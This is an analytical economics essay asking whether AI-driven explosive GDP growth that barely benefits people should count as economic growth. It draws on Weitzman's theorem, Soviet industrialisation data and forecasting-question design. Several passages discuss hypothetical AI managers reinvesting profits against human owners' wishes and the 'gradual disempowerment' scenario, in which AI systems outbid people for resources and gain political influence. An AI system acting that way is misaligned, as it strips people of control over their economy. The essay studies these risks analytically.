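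Weitzman calls his assumptions "heroic". He assumes a single consumption good, competitive markets, and investors who foresee the future correctly. He also assumes a constant interest rate, on the grounds that real returns have shown little long-run trend, but explosive growth could easily end that stability. The accounts must also be complete, so that every source of future consumption, including skills, knowledge and fish stocks, appears as capital at its proper price. Real accounts fall well short of this. For example, if technology improves without anyone paying for the improvement, net product understates what people will be able to consume.

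The theorem does not extend to GDP, which includes the replacement of worn-out machines. *Productivity versus welfare* (2002), a Bank of England paper, recommends GDP for measuring output but Weitzman's net product, deflated by consumer prices, for measuring welfare. The choice of deflator matters a lot when chips get cheaper. Suppose people consume 75 and companies spend 25 on net additions to their chips. A year later chips cost half as much, so the same spending buys twice as many. Net product has risen from 100 to 125 at the old prices, but it is still 100 when deflated by consumer prices, which have not changed.

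### When the consumption never comes

People in the 5% economy could postpone consumption for much longer than a year.

| Plan | Consumption in year 1 | Net investment in year 1 | Constant consumption with the same present value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invest nothing | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Invest a fifth of net product every year | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Reinvest everything for 50 years, then consume all net product | 0 | 100 | 100 |
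| Reinvest everything forever | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Suppose net product starts at 100 and grows by 5% a year while people invest all of it and consume nothing. After 50 years they can begin consuming 1,147 a year, which makes up for the wait at 5% interest. The national accounts for those 50 years would be identical if people never began consuming, even though they would then get nothing from the investment.

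Weitzman's theorem does not cover the plan of reinvesting everything forever. It requires the present value of a year's net product to shrink towards zero for years further in the future, a condition stated in *Weitzman (1976)*, Mukoyama's (2021) short version of the proof. When an economy reinvests everything, net product grows at the interest rate, so the net product of any future year is worth 100 today.

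The robot economy whose people always consume 10 units a year fails the same condition. Its net product in the first year is 40, and people could consume 40 a year forever if they stopped adding robots. *On the Welfare Significance of Green Accounting as Taught by Parable* (Weitzman and Löfgren, 1997) describes net product as a measure of the economy's "future power to consume", and people in the robot economy never use three-quarters of that power.

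The theorem also assumes that the people whose welfare it measures own the capital. Suppose AI systems own half the capital in the 5% economy and people own the other half. Net product is still 100, and the price of each machine still reflects what it will earn its owner, but people can expect only 50 a year. Statisticians already leave foreign owners' profits out of national income, though not out of GDP. They would still count the profits of a domestic company without shareholders, even if no person in the country could ever spend them.

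Dasgupta (2008), in *The Welfare Economic Theory of Green National Accounts*, rejects net product as a welfare index even for ordinary economies. He prefers the total value of all capital, with each asset priced by what it contributes to social well-being. If only people's well-being counted, a machine that never served anyone would have a price of zero. This would solve the problem in principle, but it would require predicting which machines will eventually serve people, which is uncertain. Weitzman, however, thinks it is a mistake to treat the value of the capital stock as a measure of welfare.

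### Owning machines and controlling them

The same GDP could come from an economy where people own the machines and choose to postpone consumption, or from one where people legally own the machines but don't control them. For example, their shares might carry no votes while AI managers reinvest all the profits. AI systems might also themselves own the machines, perhaps through companies without shareholders like those Argentina's government has proposed.

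| | Dividends to people | Can people raise the payout? | What people eventually consume |
|---|---|---|---|
| People own the machines and postpone consumption | Low for now | Yes | Much more than today |
| People own the machines on paper | Low or none | No | Whatever the managers allow |
| AI systems own the machines | None | No | What people earn or receive in other ways |

Low dividends alone are weak evidence that people will never consume the results of investment, because fast-growing companies often pay none. Their shareholders can still raise cash by selling shares, but this only moves spending power from the buyer to the seller. Owners as a group can consume more only if the machines make more things for people or obtain those things through trade.

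Control is more informative, and outsiders can partly check it in advance. A company's charter shows whether shareholders can replace the managers, order a dividend or close the company and divide up its assets. But legal control is of little use if the machines can't do anything people want, and converting an economy of chip factories into one that serves households might take years. If dividends rose modestly and people managed to spend the increase on real goods, that would be good evidence of both legal and practical control.

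Share prices could also help show whether people will ever consume the results of investment. If investors came to believe that a company would never pay out anything, its shares should sell for much less than its machines cost to build. The national accounts would still record the machines at cost, so a widening gap between that figure and the shares' market value would be a warning. Speculators could hide the gap for a time by buying shares in the hope of reselling them.

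Only people's actual consumption would settle the question, and that evidence may come too late to be useful. A decade without any rise in consumption would not show that people had lost control, since they might be ten years into a 50-year plan.

### Soviet industrialisation, 1928–40

The Soviet Union tried something similar with people instead of robots. From 1928, its Five-Year Plans put heavy industry ahead of consumer goods. Investment rose from 8% of national output in 1928 to more than 20% in the mid-1930s (Allen 2001, *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy*). The people nominally owned nearly all the factories through the state, but they had no practical way to vote for more shoes and fewer steel mills.

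Estimates of output growth depend heavily on the prices used. Using 1928 prices, the American economist Abram Bergson estimated growth of 11.9% a year between 1928 and 1937, well below the official Soviet figure of 16.7%. Machinery was scarce and expensive in 1928, so that year's prices give the fastest-growing industries a large weight. Figures at 1937 prices in Allen's *A Reassessment of the Soviet Industrial Revolution* imply growth of only about 5% a year between 1928 and 1939. *Economic Growth, Soviet*, an encyclopedia article by the economist Gur Ofer, gives 5.8% for 1928–40 and is the source of the table below.

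| Average growth per year | 1928–40 | 1950–60 | 1960–70 | 1970–80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNP per head | 3.6% | 3.3% | 3.6% | 1.6% |
| Consumption per head | 1.4% | 3.3% | 3.9% | 2.5% |
| Capital | 9.0% | 9.5% | 8.0% | 7.4% |

Over the twelve years to 1940, these rates compound to a rise of about 53% in output per head but only 18% in consumption per head.

Even the 18% is in dispute. Bergson concluded that consumption per head did not rise in the 1930s, and most historians long agreed. Allen (1998), in *The Standard of Living in the Soviet Union, 1928–1940*, finds that it rose 27% between 1928 and 1937. The disagreement is partly about method. Earlier researchers adjusted consumer spending for inflation, which was hard to do well because food prices on the unregulated farmers' markets had risen thirty-fold during the first Five-Year Plan. Allen added up the output of farms and factories,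 using data that Bergson did not have. He also finds that the food supply rose from about 2,500 calories per person per day in the late 1920s to 2,900 in the late 1930s, although it collapsed in between.

Both sides accept that real wages in most urban jobs fell, but average consumption could still rise because millions of people moved from poor villages to somewhat less poor cities. Suppose 80 villagers consume 50 each and 20 city dwellers consume 100 each, for an average of 60. If 20 villagers move to the city and consumption there falls to 90 each, the average rises to 66, although nobody who stayed put has gained. In *Stalinism in Post-Communist Perspective*, Harrison (1997) uses this kind of migration to explain Janet Chapman's earlier figures. She found a long fall in urban wages, but her estimates also suggest that household purchases per head were probably slightly higher in 1937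 than in 1928.

Harrison was replying to Steven Rosefielde, who had argued that consumption per head rose little or fell, and that the goods were worthless because they could not compete on world markets. Harrison thought this went too far. He pointed out that someone who can't buy a new Ford will gladly drive an old Moskvich, so a car that fails on the world market can still be worth something to its driver. He also defended counting investment as a benefit, partly because it would raise later consumption and partly because building factories had given people jobs, though the point about jobs would not apply to robots that build robots.

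Much of the investment did reach consumers later. By Ofer's figures, consumption per head doubled between 1950 and 1970 and grew about as fast as output per head. But his earlier survey, *Soviet Economic Growth* (Ofer, 1988), reports that consumption fell from 64% of GNP in 1950 to 55% in 1980. *The Record of Soviet Economic Growth, 1928–1965* (Kaplan, 1970) finds that consumption per head rose much faster than in the United States after the war but remained less than half the American level.

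It is harder to show that consumers needed the sacrifices of the 1930s. The Soviet planner Grigory Fel'dman argued in the 1920s that a country should first build machines that make machines, because these would later equip the consumer industries. Allen tested the idea by simulating the economy with different shares of machinery and construction going back into heavy industry. In his simulations, raising the share from 7% to 23%, roughly what the planners did, increased consumption per head by 1940, while forcing peasants onto collective farms added little to growth. The countryside in his model had many underemployed workers whom new factories could employ, so the results are weaker evidence for economies without such a reserve.

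The famine that followed collectivisation killed millions of people, who received none of the later consumption. Weitzman's formula adds up consumption over time regardless of who gets it. When a country postpones consumption for decades, the people who go without are often not the people who benefit.

### Can an economy save too much?

By the 1970s the Soviet capital stock was still growing by 7.4% a year, while output grew by 2.5%. Weitzman had earlier estimated that Soviet machines were poor substitutes for workers, which would explain why adding more machines helped less and less once everyone had a job. Allen puts more of the blame on bad investment decisions. Either way, a growing share of output was going into capital that yielded little.

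In growth theory, an economy overaccumulates if it saves so much that everyone could consume more by saving less. Suppose a fixed number of workers with K machines make 2√K units a year, and a tenth of the machines wear out each year. The table shows how much output is left for people to consume after the worn-out machines are replaced.

| Machines | GDP | Replacement | Consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
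| 25 | 10 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 100 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 225 | 30 | 22.5 | 7.5 |
| 400 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

Consumption is highest with 100 machines, a level economists call the golden rule. A country with 225 machines has a 50% higher GDP than one with 100 but consumes 25% less. It could stop replacing machines for about eight years, consume everything it made in that time, and then consume 10 a year forever. Nobody would be worse off in any year. The problem would show up in NDP, which equals consumption when the number of machines is constant.

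Economists usually test for overaccumulation by checking whether the return on capital stays below the growth rate. If it does, the economy is saving too much. With 225 machines, one more would add less output than its upkeep uses, so the return is negative, which is below the growth rate of zero.

Returns might not diminish if robots replace workers. In the robot economy, the return stays at 40% and growth never exceeds it, so by the usual test, people are never saving too much.

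But the test can miss a real problem. In the tenth year of that economy, people consume 10 units, or about 1% of output. If they keep consuming that share, their consumption grows by about 39% a year and passes 270 units within another decade. Consuming more now would leave less for later, so these people are extremely patient but are not overaccumulating.

If they instead stay at 10 units forever, they are overaccumulating capital. They could stop adding robots in the tenth year and consume 630 units a year from then on without reducing anyone's later consumption. An economy that reinvests 99% of its output may therefore be saving for later consumption or wasting output, depending on whether people's consumption ever starts to grow.

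If people want only 10 units, the extra robots do not benefit them, but may not harm them either. If people want more and their own companies will not provide it, they do not control what they own. If AI systems own the robots, people cannot consume more by saving less, because the savings are not theirs.

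## Should explosive growth that barely benefits people count as explosive economic growth?

In its third year, the robot economy grows by 32% while people still consume 10 units. That passes the usual threshold for explosive growth, but a person could reasonably refuse to call it explosive economic growth. The label matters because people bet money on whether growth will reach the threshold and use the threshold to judge how much AI might change society.

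Davidson, who set the 30% threshold, illustrates it with ten years' worth of improvements to housing, medical care and software arriving in one year. But he writes that explosive growth "would not necessarily be a good outcome", because that depends on how it affects human welfare and the planet. So he does not make human benefit part of the definition.

He describes gross world product both as the number of people multiplied by their average income and as the value of everything the world produces. He treats these as equivalent because all the money spent on goods and services becomes somebody's income. They differ if some of the income goes to AI systems, or to companies that no person owns. Suppose AI systems own the robots and give people 10 units a year. Between the second year and the third, the value of production rises from 65 to 86, but people's total income stays at 10.

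### Growth as command over resources

A fast-growing machine economy matters to people even if they consume nothing it makes, because it competes with them for resources and influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control of the economy step by step, without AI systems seizing power. It argues that the economy now mostly serves people because they do most of the work and most of the buying. Consumer spending is about 70% of US GDP, and pay for labour is about 60%. If AI systems did the work, most wages would disappear, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

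In the milder version of the scenario, people keep plenty of money, perhaps from shares or a basic income, but direct a shrinking share of the economy. Nearly all activity might eventually go into building computing infrastructure and running computations for goals that have nothing to do with people. In the harsher version, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy looks rich.

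Suppose a country can generate at most 40 units of electricity a year. People and AI firms each spend $20 on it, so the price is $1 a unit and each group gets 20 units. The machine economy then grows until AI firms spend $180. The price rises to $5, and people's $20 now buys only 4 units. An economist who left the machine economy out of the growth figures because people got nothing from it would miss the cause of the price rise. In practice, supply would usually increase, and people who owned shares in the AI firms could afford to spend more, so this outcome is not inevitable.

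Kulveit and colleagues call the machine economy's expansion economic growth, and they worry that this growth would hide people's loss of influence. They also expect economic power to turn into political power. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would depend less on its citizens, and AI companies could spend some of their wealth on changing the rules.

Ordinary usage supports calling this growth even though it barely benefits people. Historians disagree about how fast the Soviet economy grew in the 1930s and whether consumption rose at all, but they still describe the new steel mills, which made the state more powerful, as growth.

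However, GDP measures command over resources only loosely. It counts the electricity that machines use up within the year only through the price of final products, and that electricity might be much of what they take from people. A reader of a LessWrong post about Davidson's report asked, "Does grey goo count as GDP?" Grey goo is a hypothetical swarm of tiny machines that turn everything around them into copies of themselves. It could take over every resource on Earth, but it would probably add nothing to GDP because it would have no owners and make no sales. Figures for energy and land use would be a better warning than GDP for anyone worried about power and resources.

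### Growth as meeting wants

Samuel Hammond makes the opposite case in the Foundation for American Innovation's essay on the limits to explosive growth. He argues that planets made entirely of diamond would have a GDP of zero because no human is there to value them. He regards GDP as a "social construction" that depends on what human buyers and sellers think things are worth, so AI systems do not create value merely by working. He also doubts that space projects would raise living standards. Hammond writes that his own welfare does not improve if a technology billionaire sends robots to make Mars habitable.

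The billionaire is a weaker example than the diamond planets. Nobody has produced anything on those planets, so ordinary accounting also puts their GDP at zero. But the billionaire wants robots on Mars and pays for them, so by Hammond's standard they have value to a human buyer. The project may benefit no one else, but the same is true of a private yacht, which GDP counts as consumption.

Hammond's argument applies better to a machine economy that has no human owners, or whose owners have lost control of it. If it serves nobody's wants, anything it takes from people leaves them worse off. In the electricity example, people lose 16 units a year. If they got nothing in return, accounts drawn up from their point of view would show a loss, however much the machines built.

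A strict test of benefit would also change how economists describe today's economy. *AI will not supercharge GDP growth*, an essay in the Gulf Times, argues that a large and probably growing share of economic activity is zero-sum. If one law firm uses AI to analyse every possible precedent, the opposing firm can do the same, and neither gains a lasting advantage.

According to the essay, such contests also add nothing to measured growth, but that depends on who pays. If two companies each spend 5 more on suing each other and their sales stay the same, GDP does not change, because their legal fees are inputs. If two divorcing spouses each spend 5 more on lawyers without cutting their other spending, household consumption rises by 10.

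Hammond raises the related problem of spending on status. He expects richer people to spend more on keeping up with their neighbours, so GDP could keep rising while becoming a worse guide to well-being. A strict test would have to exclude this spending too, and statisticians would then have to judge what each purchase was for, as Nordhaus and Tobin did with commuting.

A narrower rule that leaves out only output serving no person would be easier to defend. But even that rule is hard to apply to investment, because a chip factory that serves nobody this year may serve people later.

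### Is anyone there to benefit?

These arguments consider only people. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines "a Disneyland without children", a society with structures more intricate than anything on Earth today but without any being that is conscious or whose welfare matters morally.

Bostrom's image suggests that the right word for a machine economy's growth might depend on whether AI systems can fare well or badly. If they cannot, its factories and data centres benefit no one, but if they can, the same economy may benefit them, and its growth might deserve the same name as growth that benefits people.

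Bostrom writes that the empty society would have "economic miracles" with nobody there to benefit. His wording fits the view that such growth is real but worthless better than the view that it isn't growth.

Korinek's story of the two islands comes closer to making growth depend on welfare. In it, humans measure their own well-being and call the measure human GDP, and the AIs measure theirs and call it AI GDP. If we take the story literally, the AIs could have a GDP only if they had well-being to measure. But his model of machines absorbing resources does not require AIs to have well-being, and neither does the AI GDP that he and McKelvey later estimated.

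Since nobody knows whether AI systems will have welfare, an economist might weight their consumption by the probability that they do. Suppose people consume 10 units in each of two years, while AI systems' own consumption rises from 20 to 60. Total consumption grows by 133%, from 30 to 70, if AI systems have welfare, and stays at 10 if they don't. With a weight of 25%, it grows by 67%, from 15 to 25. The weighted figure might help someone decide what to do under uncertainty, but it is the wrong growth rate whether or not AI systems have welfare.

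Consumption could also be a poor guide to how AI systems fare. A conscious AI might be miserable at work and use more electricity the longer it worked, so doubling its electricity use could double its misery. Consumption is an imperfect guide to people's welfare too, but people usually choose what they buy.

### Using more than one number

Economists could report several measures of growth, because a single rate cannot describe both what the machines are doing and what is happening to people. When Davidson asked reviewers whether 30% growth was the right question, Korinek replied that it covered an important part of the subject but left out the possibility of a transformed world with a stagnant human economy.

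Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) imagines a case where headline GDP is misleading. Brady (2026) credits the essay to James Van Geelen, who founded the investment research firm, and the AI entrepreneur Alap Shah. They present it as a scenario, not a prediction, and write it as a memo from June 2028. In the story, AI has replaced many office workers, and companies have spent their record profits on more computing. Commentators use the term "ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but "never circulates through the real economy".

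The scenario does not include explosive growth. Nominal GDP grows at single-digit rates at first, and by the second quarter of 2027 real GDP has fallen for two quarters in a row. Laid-off workers have less to spend, and machines don't buy discretionary goods.

In the essay's example, a company used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million and $20 million. If its sales do not change, its value added falls by $15 million, because the AI it buys is an input. The AI supplier's value added rises by $15 million, assuming it buys nothing extra, so GDP stays the same. If the supplier hires nobody, wages fall by $30 million and profits rise by $30 million. That money belongs to the companies' owners, so it has not vanished from the economy, although the word "ghost" implies that it has. GDP falls only if the workers cut their spending by more than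 the owners and their companies increase theirs, including spending on data centres.

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* that the trading firm said the essay showed ignorance of macroeconomic fundamentals. The term "ghost GDP" deserves some of that criticism, but the essay's scenario is still a good reason to watch wages and labour's share of GDP alongside GDP itself. In the scenario, real wage growth collapses while GDP is still rising, and labour's share falls from 56% in 2024 to 46% in 2028. Figures for both already exist, so a government could notice the problem without a new theory of output.

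*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, describes an economy that appears to thrive as people lose their economic role, while Citrini Research describes a slump. The main difference is whether other spending replaces lost household spending. In the first scenario, AI systems command more and more resources and keep economic activity high. In the Citrini scenario, spending on AI continues but does not make up for what households stop buying.

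*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. A slump might interrupt that progress, though in the Citrini scenario companies keep buying AI during the recession because it is cheaper than staff. Total output would then depend on whether the owners invested enough to make up for the lost household demand, the point on which Kalecki disagreed with Tugan-Baranovsky.

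Using several measures of growth makes it easier for people to pick the one that suits them. In the robot economy, a government could claim 32% growth while its opponents complained that consumption was flat, and both would be right. Economists could prevent some of this confusion by always naming the measure, for example by saying that the robot economy has explosive growth in GDP but no growth in human consumption. Few people would dispute that description, though they might still disagree about whether such growth was worth having.

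### Large benefits with little measured growth

People could also gain enormously while GDP hardly grows. In the Gulf Times essay's scenario for 2070, AI has helped produce a drug that gives everyone a 100-year life in perfect health. Automated factories make it using cheap fusion power, so it adds almost nothing to world GDP. The essay concludes that the more powerful a technology is, the faster it disappears from measured GDP.

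As evidence, it cites the economist Martin Feldstein, who wrote in 2017 that low growth estimates failed to reflect remarkable improvements in health care, internet services and entertainment. Smartphones had thousands of times more processing power than the biggest computers of the 1960s, but the telecoms sector's share of GDP had hardly changed.

Shares of GDP are measured at current prices, so a constant share does not prove that the growth figures left out the improvement. Suppose people spend 90 on other goods and 10 on the wonder drug while it is under patent. When the patent expires, the price falls by 99% and ten times as many people take the drug. Spending on it falls to 1, and nominal GDP falls from 100 to 91 if nothing else changes.

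Output, however, rises from 100 to 190 at the old prices and from 90.1 to 91 at the new prices. The Fisher index combines the two measures and gives growth of 39%, so real GDP would grow explosively for a year if statisticians treated the cheap and expensive versions as the same drug.

The essay's argument is stronger for a drug that costs almost nothing from the start. Such a drug never accounts for much spending, so real GDP hardly rises even if everyone begins taking it. The extra years of healthy life have no market price, and they would affect GDP only indirectly, for example if healthier people worked longer.

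SemiAnalysis' *AI Dark Output* argues that something similar is already happening. It uses "dark output" to mean AI work that national accounts cannot currently capture, even though the money, power and water it uses and the jobs it displaces are obvious. This is roughly the reverse of ghost GDP, which appears in the accounts but supposedly does people no good.

Hammond describes a more extreme case, in which people upload their minds to virtual worlds where they could own a thousand cars for the cost of the electricity. Production of real goods would collapse even though people had everything they wanted. He thinks 30% GDP growth would be meaningless there.

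It is clearer to use "economic growth" for output and to describe separately how much people benefit. If the robot economy's expansion is not explosive growth because people gain nothing from it, then the arrival of a free wonder drug arguably is explosive growth, even if GDP rises by only 2%, which would be an odd use of the term.

### Four worlds

The table below shows one year's real growth in each of four simple worlds.

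- Robots multiply: the robot economy goes from its second year to its third, and the robots have no welfare.
- AI systems have welfare: the AI systems that work for rival bakeries increase their electricity use from 20 to 120, while bread sales stay at 200. The electricity meets the systems' own needs.
- A boom pays out later: people build robots as before, but in the tenth year they stop adding to the number and consume 630 units instead of 10.
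- Abundance with flat GDP: a nearly free drug gives everyone a long and healthy life, and the rest of the economy grows by 2%.

| World | GDP | NDP | Human consumption | Consumption by all beings with welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots multiply | 32% | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| AI systems have welfare | 0% | 0% | 0% | 45% |
| A boom pays out later (third year) | 32% | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| A boom pays out later (tenth year) | 39% | 39% | 6,200% | 6,200% |
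| Abundance with flat GDP | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

When robots multiply, GDP and NDP grow explosively but neither measure of consumption does. When the bakeries' AI systems have welfare, only the broadest measure of consumption grows explosively. With the nearly free drug, no measure in the table grows explosively, although people might value the change more than anything else that happened that century. To capture that value, economists would need to measure what people would pay for longer and healthier lives, as Trammell and Jones do.

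GDP and NDP agree in every row because the robots wear out at a constant rate. They would differ if the boom consisted of replacing short-lived machines.

In GATE, Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation, the best plan is to invest heavily in AI early because consumption rises massively later. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that this plan would have put $25 trillion into AI in 2025, or about 24% of gross world product. Allowing for uncertain returns, and for developers' inability to capture all the benefits, reduces the figure to about 15%.

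Potlogea and Ho accept that the model may have important errors that investors can see. The model's case for investing also depends on people eventually getting the consumption. If people never got it, the same investment would produce the world in which robots multiply.

### How forecasting questions define output

Two forecasters can agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether a bet on 30% growth has been won. If robots multiply, a forecaster who goes by GDP would say it has, but one who thinks growth must benefit people might say it hasn't. They could also disagree about the bakeries if only one of them counted the AI systems as consumers. Published forecasting questions avoid some of these disputes by relying on official statistics.

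Manifold's *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%* resolves yes if gross world product in any year before 2035 exceeds 130% of its previous peak, the same rule that Erdil and Besiroglu use. It defines output as the market value of all final goods and services, adjusted for inflation. Its main sources are the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the United Nations, and the question's author may exclude figures that seem unreliable. The question does not define "final", so in practice the SNA's rules determine which goods count. Under those rules, it would resolve yes if robots multiplied, but no in the bakeries example.

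The Manifold question names both the World Bank and the IMF as sources but does not specify which takes priority, and the choice could matter as much as the treatment of AI. The World Bank usually combines countries' output at market exchange rates. The IMF's headline world growth rate uses purchasing power parities, which adjust for differences in price levels. The United States produces about a quarter of world output at market exchange rates but only about 15% at purchasing power parities. If American output grew by 140% in a year and no other country grew, world growth would be about 35% by the World Bank's method and 21% by the IMF's.

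Other questions use different thresholds. Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet* (2024) is about the economist's bet that the world's real output will not exceed its previous peak by more than 30% in any year before 2043. Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) is about growth of at least 30% in any of the following 15 years. Its headline does not mention a previous peak, so under the headline alone, a rebound from a disaster would count. A related question is whether world output will double within four years, which requires growth of only 19% a year. None of these headlines specifies whose consumption counts.

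*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (August 2026) sets out a bet with more careful terms. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others stake $60,000 that US real GDP per person will rise by at least 15% within a year, measured from its previous peak, by the end of 2033. Benjamin Moll, the economist who argued with Imas that double-digit growth is very unlikely soon, and one other person stake $240,000 against it. The official series from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) decides the result. The terms count only human beings in the population, even if official statistics someday include AI systems.

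That clause protects the population figure but not the GDP figure. Suppose ordinary GDP per person grows from 100 to 104. If the BEA began counting AI systems as consumers, and their consumption grew from 6 to 20 per human, the total would grow from 106 to 124, a 17% increase. MacAskill's side would win because of a change in classification. An arbiter settles disputed or ambiguous results, for example if the BEA abandons the series, but the terms do not mention a change in what GDP includes.

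Statistical agencies usually apply new definitions to past years, which limits their effect on measured growth. SemiAnalysis notes that a 2013 revision to US GDP, which added research and development and other intellectual property, raised total production in the 1990s by about $3.6 trillion. The growth rate rose only marginally because the addition was similar from year to year. Adding AI systems' consumption could still raise the growth rate after statisticians revised earlier years, because that consumption could grow much faster than the rest of GDP. The bet settles as soon as any BEA release includes a qualifying quarter, so revised figures for a past year could decide it.

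### A clearer question

A better forecasting question would fix the definition of output and ask about human consumption separately. For example:

> Will real gross world product in any calendar year before 2050 exceed 130% of its level in every earlier year? Output means GDP as the 2025 System of National Accounts defines it. Investment counts whether or not people ever consume the results, and output from AI systems that nobody owns counts in the same way as output from a company. If a later standard treats AI systems as consumers, the resolver subtracts the resulting addition to GDP from every year's figure. World growth is the average of countries' official real growth rates, weighted by their GDP in the previous year at market exchange rates. The resolver uses the figures available 18 months after the year ends and ignores later revisions. If suitable figures do not exist, three national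 accountants, whom both sides name in advance, estimate them. Separately, will real consumption per human being exceed 130% of its level in every earlier year? Consumption means final consumption by households, governments and non-profit institutions serving households, excluding purchases mainly for AI systems' own use.

If robots multiplied, the output question would resolve yes and the consumption question no. In the boom that benefits people later, the output question would resolve yes first, and the consumption question would follow once people consumed more. Forecasters who think growth must benefit people could bet on the consumption question, while those who care about machine capacity could bet on the output question.

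Both questions would resolve no in the scenarios with the bakeries and the nearly free drug. Forecasters interested in those scenarios would need other questions, such as whether AI systems will use more than half of the world's electricity, or whether healthy life expectancy will rise by ten years within a decade.
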